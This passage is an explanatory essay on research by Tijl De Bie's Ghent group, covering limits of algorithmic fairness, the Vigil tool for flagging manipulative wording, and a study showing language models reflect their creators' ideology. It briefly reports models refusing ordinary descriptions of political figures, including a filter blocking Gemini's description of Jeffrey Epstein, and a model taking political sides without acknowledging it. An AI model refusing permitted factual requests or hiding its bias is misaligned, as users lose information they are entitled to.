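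The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it concerns average scores. If two women score 0.6 each and two men score 0.9 and 0.3, the averages are equal, but a cut-off of 0.5 accepts both women and only one man. Buyl and De Bie noted that unfair models can therefore satisfy their constraints when a cut-off is used, and that the constraints can miss a non-linear link with a continuous trait such as age, as when a classifier favours the middle-aged over both the young and the old.

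In *ReCon* (2023), Mashayekhi, Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie used optimal transport to reduce congestion in job recommendation. Congestion arises when a program recommends the same few vacancies to many job seekers. *FEIR* (2023), by Nan Li, Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie, addressed the related problem of recommending scarce positions without leaving some people envious of others' recommendations or outmatched by rivals for the positions recommended to them.

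### What a fairness constraint leaves open

*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) sets out eight problems that better algorithms alone cannot solve. The essay appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2024. Several of its points apply directly to Buyl and De Bie's own method.

One problem is the lack of reliable labels. A program that predicts crime usually learns from arrests, but police arrest more people where they patrol more. If the labels are biased, so are the error rates based on them. Equalised odds, the fairness definition on which the transport method performed best, depends on those error rates, so biased labels can undermine it.

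Comparisons between groups can also give different results at different levels. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 per cent of male applicants but only 35 per cent of women. Yet in most of the departments that Buyl and De Bie examined, women had the higher admission rate. Their overall rate was lower because they had applied more often to departments that rejected most candidates. The overall figures therefore suggest discrimination against women, but the departmental figures do not.

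Averages can also hide unfairness within a group. Suppose 100 people in each of four groups apply for a job:

| | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men accepted | 30 | 70 | 100 of 200 |
| Women accepted | 70 | 30 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

A classifier can accept 50 per cent of men, of women and of people of each skin tone, but only 30 per cent of darker-skinned women. It would satisfy the constraints in Buyl and De Bie's experiment on incomes, which imposed one for sex and another for race. Checking every combination of traits does not solve the problem in general, because ten traits with two values each produce 1,024 groups, many too small for reliable statistics, and traits such as ethnicity and disability do not divide neatly into categories.

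Almost all the methods also require data on each person's protected traits. People may have good reasons to withhold this data, because revealing their sexual orientation, for example, can expose them to harm. The European Commission's proposed AI Act included an exception allowing developers to process such data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, and the law adopted in 2024 contains a similar one. This removes part of the legal obstacle, but people may still be unwilling to share the data.

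Even with perfect data, someone has to choose a definition of fairness. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified, but only 20 of 100 in another. A classifier accepts 80 per cent of the qualified and 10 per cent of the unqualified in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
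| Acceptance rate | 45% | 24% |
| Share of those accepted who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The acceptance rates differ, so demographic parity fails. An acceptance is also a less reliable sign of being qualified in group B.

A similar conflict lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, an American program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Critics pointed out that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Supporters replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, whatever their race. Researchers later proved that, except in trivial cases, no program can meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. *Maximal fairness* (2023), by Marybeth Defrance and De Bie, examines which fairness measures can be satisfied together.

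Asking the public does not settle the choice either. Buyl and De Bie cited experiments in which people disagreed about what was fair and judged a system more favourably when its decision benefited them.

The remaining problems concern how organisations use the technology. Developers can correct only the biases they think to look for, and a solution for one setting may fail in another. Even when a score is fair, a biased official can still make an unfair decision. An organisation could also use a fairness measure, carelessly or deliberately, to make an unjust practice look acceptable.

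Some of these limits are firmer than others. The conflict between definitions is a mathematical result, so no new algorithm will remove it. The shortage of sensitive data depends on law and trust, which can change. Better auditing can reduce blind spots but not eliminate them.

The two papers are compatible because they address different decisions. Optimal transport helps a developer meet a chosen constraint with little loss of accuracy, but people still have to choose the constraint, decide which groups to compare and judge whether the labels are sound. Buyl and De Bie acknowledged this in the technical paper too, warning that a fairness method used without regard to its context may reinforce the injustice it was meant to correct.

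They also concluded that technical tools should let users choose among definitions. *fairret* (2024), by Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, is a general framework for building fairness penalties into training. *ABCFair* (2024), by the same three, is a benchmark that users can adapt to different settings when comparing fairness methods.

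## Language models, ideology and manipulation, 2024 to 2026

De Bie's second large ERC project, VIGILIA, is about how people respond to what they read. He won an Advanced Grant for it in the ERC's 2023 call, when such grants were normally worth up to €2.5 million over five years. According to CORDIS's *Battling cognitive biases in the post-truth era*, the project's starting hypothesis is that we are approaching a "post-truth society", in which nobody can tell fact from fiction except on trivial questions.

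The reasoning is that people rely on mental shortcuts, which can lead to biases and poor decisions. These biases can grow in a networked society because people depend on one another to form opinions. Generative AI may make matters worse by producing convincing falsehoods cheaply and in large numbers. This prediction about society motivated the research and is not one of its results. De Bie's team planned to study parts of this process, including how biases affect trust, the spread of information and polarisation.

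The team also planned tools called VIrtual GuardIan AngeLs, or VIGILs, for news readers, journalists, scientists and politicians. These would use LLMs to detect cognitive bias triggers and would build on FORSIED's models of what a user believes.

### A browser extension for persuasive wording

In April 2026, *Vigil* (Kang, Noels and De Bie, 2026) presented the first of these tools, an open-source Chrome extension. A cognitive bias trigger is wording that sets off a particular bias in a reader, whether or not the text is true. For example, loaded language encourages people to judge by their feelings, and repetition makes a claim seem truer. Existing tools mostly rate an article's source or pick out claims to check, so they can miss a true statement in a reliable newspaper that is worded to manipulate.

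Vigil is a browser extension that tracks the reader's scrolling on X or a news site. When the reader clicks "Analyze", it checks the text on screen for 14 types of bias trigger. It underlines each suspect phrase, names the bias and explains the problem. The reader can then ask an LLM to rewrite the text more neutrally, and can restore the original with one click.

One detector matches fixed patterns of words and works almost instantly. The other uses an LLM, which can run in the browser, on the user's own server or on a company's servers. Only the last option sends text off the user's machine.

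Kang and colleagues tested the LLM detector on 75 news articles in which human annotators had marked propaganda techniques. They used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision, the share of reported techniques that are correct, with recall, the share of actual techniques that the detector finds. With a basic prompt from an earlier study, GPT-4o scored 0.581, about the same as that study reported. Vigil's own prompt, which also requires the exact phrases and an explanation of each, scored 0.533, with a precision of 0.626.

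Those two figures imply a recall of about 0.46. For every 100 techniques the annotators found, Vigil would correctly report about 46 and miss 54, and it would also make about 28 false reports. Kang and colleagues favoured precision because they expected false alarms to damage users' trust more than missed triggers would.

For the test, the team matched each propaganda technique to the cognitive bias it is thought to exploit, because they knew of no dataset of bias triggers. The score therefore measures how well the program recognises propaganda techniques. It reveals little about cognitive bias itself and does not show whether the wording misleads anyone. The team also scored each article as a whole, so the program gets credit for reporting loaded language in an article that contains some, even if it underlines the wrong phrase.

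Protecting privacy may also reduce accuracy. A small model running in the browser was about as fast as a cloud model, with a median of 3.4 seconds compared with 3.9, but Kang and colleagues did not report the small model's accuracy.

A second detector looks for moralising language, such as an appeal to fairness used to press a demand. On 150 German texts, it reached an F1 score of 0.789, averaged over texts with and without moralising. The dataset creators' best score was 0.772.

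The rewrites are harder to judge, and the team had no benchmark for them. Suppose a post reads "The council's reckless scheme will bleed residents dry", and the LLM changes it to "The council's plan will raise residents' costs". The new version is calmer but omits the writer's opinion that the plan is careless. This matters most in Vigil's automatic mode, which can hide each new post until the LLM has rewritten it, so the reader sees the altered version first. Kang and colleagues left it to future work to test whether rewrites preserve meaning and whether the tool helps people reason better. They have not yet published a user study.

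### Asking models about political figures

Vigil relies on an LLM to make wording more neutral, but De Bie doubts that any LLM can be neutral itself. His main evidence comes from *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), a study that VIGILIA helped to fund. The team first posted it in October 2024, and *npj Artificial Intelligence* published it in January 2026. Lijffijt was also a co-author.

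Earlier researchers had usually given LLMs political questionnaires. The answers often changed with the wording of the question, and people rarely use chatbots this way. Buyl and colleagues instead asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people born after 1850, most of them politicians or military figures. Each model gave its descriptions in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as it supported.

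The team first prompted a model with "Tell me about" followed by a name. They then opened a new conversation with the same model, presented the description as something that "someone" had written, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. The model chose one of five answers from "very negative" to "very positive", which the team converted to scores from 0 to 1. Models refused less often when the text appeared to come from somebody else.

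The team collected 307,307 responses in November and December 2024. They kept 257,417 after removing responses in which the model refused to answer or gave a description that did not match the person's Wikipedia summary, and responses about people whom too few models could describe in a given language. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the results describe models as they were in late 2024.

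Because each model rated its own text, a score reflects both how the model describes a person and how it judges that description. Two models could write the same paragraph and give it different scores. Buyl and colleagues considered using a single model as the judge, but its ideology would have affected every result. Having every model judge every description would have been too expensive and complicated the analysis.

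Having other LLMs re-rate a sample of the Ghent descriptions would have been a smaller check, but it would still have helped. It could have shown how much of each difference came from the text and how much from the rating. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) did a similar check in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*. They used one LLM to classify political figures as democratic or authoritarian, then had other LLMs repeat a tenth of the classifications and found strong agreement.

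### What a relative score means

Some models give almost everyone higher scores than other models do, so Buyl and colleagues looked at relative differences. They tagged each person with political positions, such as support for human rights or criticism of the European Union, and averaged the scores for each tag. From these averages they subtracted the tag's overall average and then the average for the model, language or region.

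Suppose there are only two models and two tags:

| | Human-rights activists | Nationalists |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, original score | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Model B, original score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model A, adjusted score | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Model B, adjusted score | −0.05 | +0.05 |

After the adjustment, model B is relatively favourable to nationalists, although it was neutral about everyone and rated nationalists lower than model A did. A neutral model can therefore appear to have a political leaning when compared with one that is not neutral.

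This possibility is a concern because models do avoid political questions. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, wrote 105 test items on American politics and let models answer freely. They measured how often a model declined to take a position, then whether its remaining answers leaned left or right. Standard models often avoided the issue rather than showing a bias. Wachter and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama model, in English, so their result may not hold for larger models or other languages.

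The first prompt asks for a description rather than an opinion, which avoids some of these refusals but not all. Google's content filter, for example, blocked Gemini's description of Jeffrey Epstein. If a model refuses mainly when a person is controversial, its average is based mostly on less controversial people.

GPT-4 assigned the tags from English Wikipedia summaries, and the team only spot-checked them, so some may be wrong. A wrong tag can lead researchers to misinterpret what a difference between two models is about, but it cannot by itself create the difference, because every model's scores use the same tags.

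### Differences by language, region and company

The clearest contrast, between progressive pluralism and conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation in the tag averages. A second contrast, between criticism of China and support for a free-market world with several centres of power, accounted for another 11.3 per cent.

Buyl and colleagues found differences at three levels:

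| Group | Relative pattern in the scores |
|---|---|
| Prompts in English, French or Spanish | Higher for people linked to human rights, equality, minorities and the environment |
| Prompts in Chinese | Higher for supporters of China, lower for its critics |
| Prompts in Arabic | Higher for free-market advocates |
| Prompts in Russian | More critical of the West |
| Western models | Higher for people linked to human rights, peace and equality |
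| Models from Arabic countries | Lower for people linked to human rights, peace and equality |
| Russian models | Higher for people linked to nationalisation and Marxism |
| Chinese models | Lower for critics of China |
| Gemini (Google), among American models | Higher for people linked to inclusion and sustainability |
| Grok (xAI), among American models | Higher for people linked to national sovereignty and central authority |
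| Qwen (Alibaba), among Chinese models | Higher for people linked to sustainability and disadvantaged groups |
| Wenxiaoyan (Baidu), among Chinese models | Higher for people linked to central economic planning |

The contrast was sharpest when both language and region differed. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

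The language effect is the best supported of these findings because another group found something similar by a different method. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues put 39 survey-style questions about each of the leaders of 197 countries to eight models, most of them newer than those in the Ghent study. The models were significantly more favourable to authoritarian leaders in Mandarin than in English.

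The regional differences are harder to interpret. The Arabic region had only two models, Jais and Silma, so its results may reflect those two models more than the region. Region and language also overlap. YandexGPT, for instance, supports only Russian and English, so Russian texts may make up a larger share of its training data than for a model that supports all six languages.

Buyl and colleagues found differences between companies' models but did not measure the views of the companies or their staff. De Bie told the psychology news site PsyPost that the models matched "what are commonly perceived to be the ideological views of their creators" (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*). The contrast between Gemini and Grok fits those perceptions. But the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were ideologically similar to Grok, which few people would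 have predicted from the companies' reputations.

### Where the differences come from

The Ghent team did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. Possible causes include the choice of training texts and later training in which people rate a model's answers.

In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues provide evidence for the first explanation. They compared a large public collection of Chinese training texts with articles that the Chinese state had written or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the collection, shared long passages with those articles, around 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent.

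They then trained an open model, Llama 2, further on Chinese texts. Training on only 6,400 state-scripted articles made its answers in Chinese more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. This experiment is the strongest evidence of cause and effect, although it used a small, older model with little Chinese in its original training data.

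Waight and colleagues also found that commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from state media and gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, models answering in a country's own language were more favourable to governments with tighter control of the media. This last result is a correlation, and other differences between the countries could contribute to it.

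Their work complicates the title of the Ghent paper, because an American company's model can repeat the Chinese government's views even if the company has no wish to promote them. Those views are common in Chinese text online, so in such cases the model reflects the people who control the source material as well as those who built it. But state media influence does not easily explain why two American models differ in English. The companies' own choices of data and training are more plausible causes, though nobody outside the companies can yet separate the effects of the two.

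### Neutrality and "freedom of AI"

De Bie concluded from these differences that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", as he told PsyPost. People from different cultures disagree about what a neutral account would look like. A model can present several viewpoints, he said, but this still involves subjective choices about what to emphasise, so choosing a model means choosing an "ideological lens".

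He told Dolan that the effects of individual LLM answers may be small in isolation but could become substantial because so many people will use LLMs. The Ghent study measured how models portray people but did not test whether those portrayals change anyone's mind.

De Bie based his proposal for regulation on an analogy with the press. Journalism cannot be free of values either, he argued, and liberal democracies respond by protecting press freedom instead of requiring every newspaper to be neutral. He suggested that "perhaps" governments should work towards a similar "freedom of AI", with rules that prevent monopolies and oligopolies but do not impose ideological limits on what AI systems produce.

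In March 2026, De Bie returned to press freedom in *Who decides what AI is allowed to say?*, an opinion piece for Ghent University on what limits to set for AI (De Bie, 2026). The piece opens with *Areopagitica*, John Milton's 1644 speech against the English Parliament's Licensing Order, which required official approval before anything could be printed.

Governments were already taking an interest in the politics of chatbots. In *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025) warned that the Trump administration's campaign for "neutral models" threatened free expression. Buyl and colleagues had raised the same general concern, arguing that because nobody can define neutrality precisely, a government could use a neutrality rule to favour its own views.

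In the Ghent paper, Buyl and colleagues also opposed monopolies, but put more weight on transparency. They proposed that regulators require developers to disclose design choices that may affect a model's ideology. They also suggested that governments could support local models, and that developers could let users adjust a model's position. They drew on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that democracy needs open competition between opposing views.

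The two proposals complement each other because competition gives people a choice of models and transparency helps them choose. Without disclosure, a reader may not know which ideological perspective a chatbot reflects. The press analogy is weakest here, because readers can compare the front pages of two newspapers, whereas a chatbot's answers are private and vary with the language and wording of the question. Starting a competitive AI company also costs far more than starting a small newspaper.

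Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, agree with De Bie that complete neutrality is impossible, but argue that neutrality can be a matter of degree and is still worth approximating. They describe eight ways to approximate it. For a single answer, a model can refuse, give related facts without taking a position, present all reasonable views or label its own bias. Across many answers, it can treat all users alike or reflect each user's views, and its developer can publish its known leanings. People can also have access to many models with different leanings.

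De Bie could object that nobody can measure the distance to a political centre that nobody can define. This objection applies to some of the methods, such as presenting all "reasonable" views, because someone must decide which views are reasonable. It applies less to treating users alike, which can be tested without agreeing on a political centre. A tester can ask where to register to vote, change only the user's location from a conservative state to a liberal one, and check that both users get equally useful answers.

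Fisher and colleagues also tried to measure how models handle political questions. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3 per cent of its answers to questions of political opinion, while about 21 per cent of answers from DeepSeek's R1 took a side without acknowledging it. But GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and on a small sample it agreed with human reviewers only 75 per cent of the time. The researchers themselves chose which type of answer to prefer for each kind of question.

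Two of their eight methods, publishing a model's leanings and encouraging a variety of models, are close to what the Ghent team proposed. The two groups disagree mainly on whether developers should also try to make each model more balanced. De Bie's argument against a legal duty of neutrality does not rule this out, since a company could do it voluntarily and explain its choices.

Fisher and colleagues also identify a limit to transparency, citing studies in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias. A label showing which way a model leans may therefore help users choose a model without protecting them from its influence.
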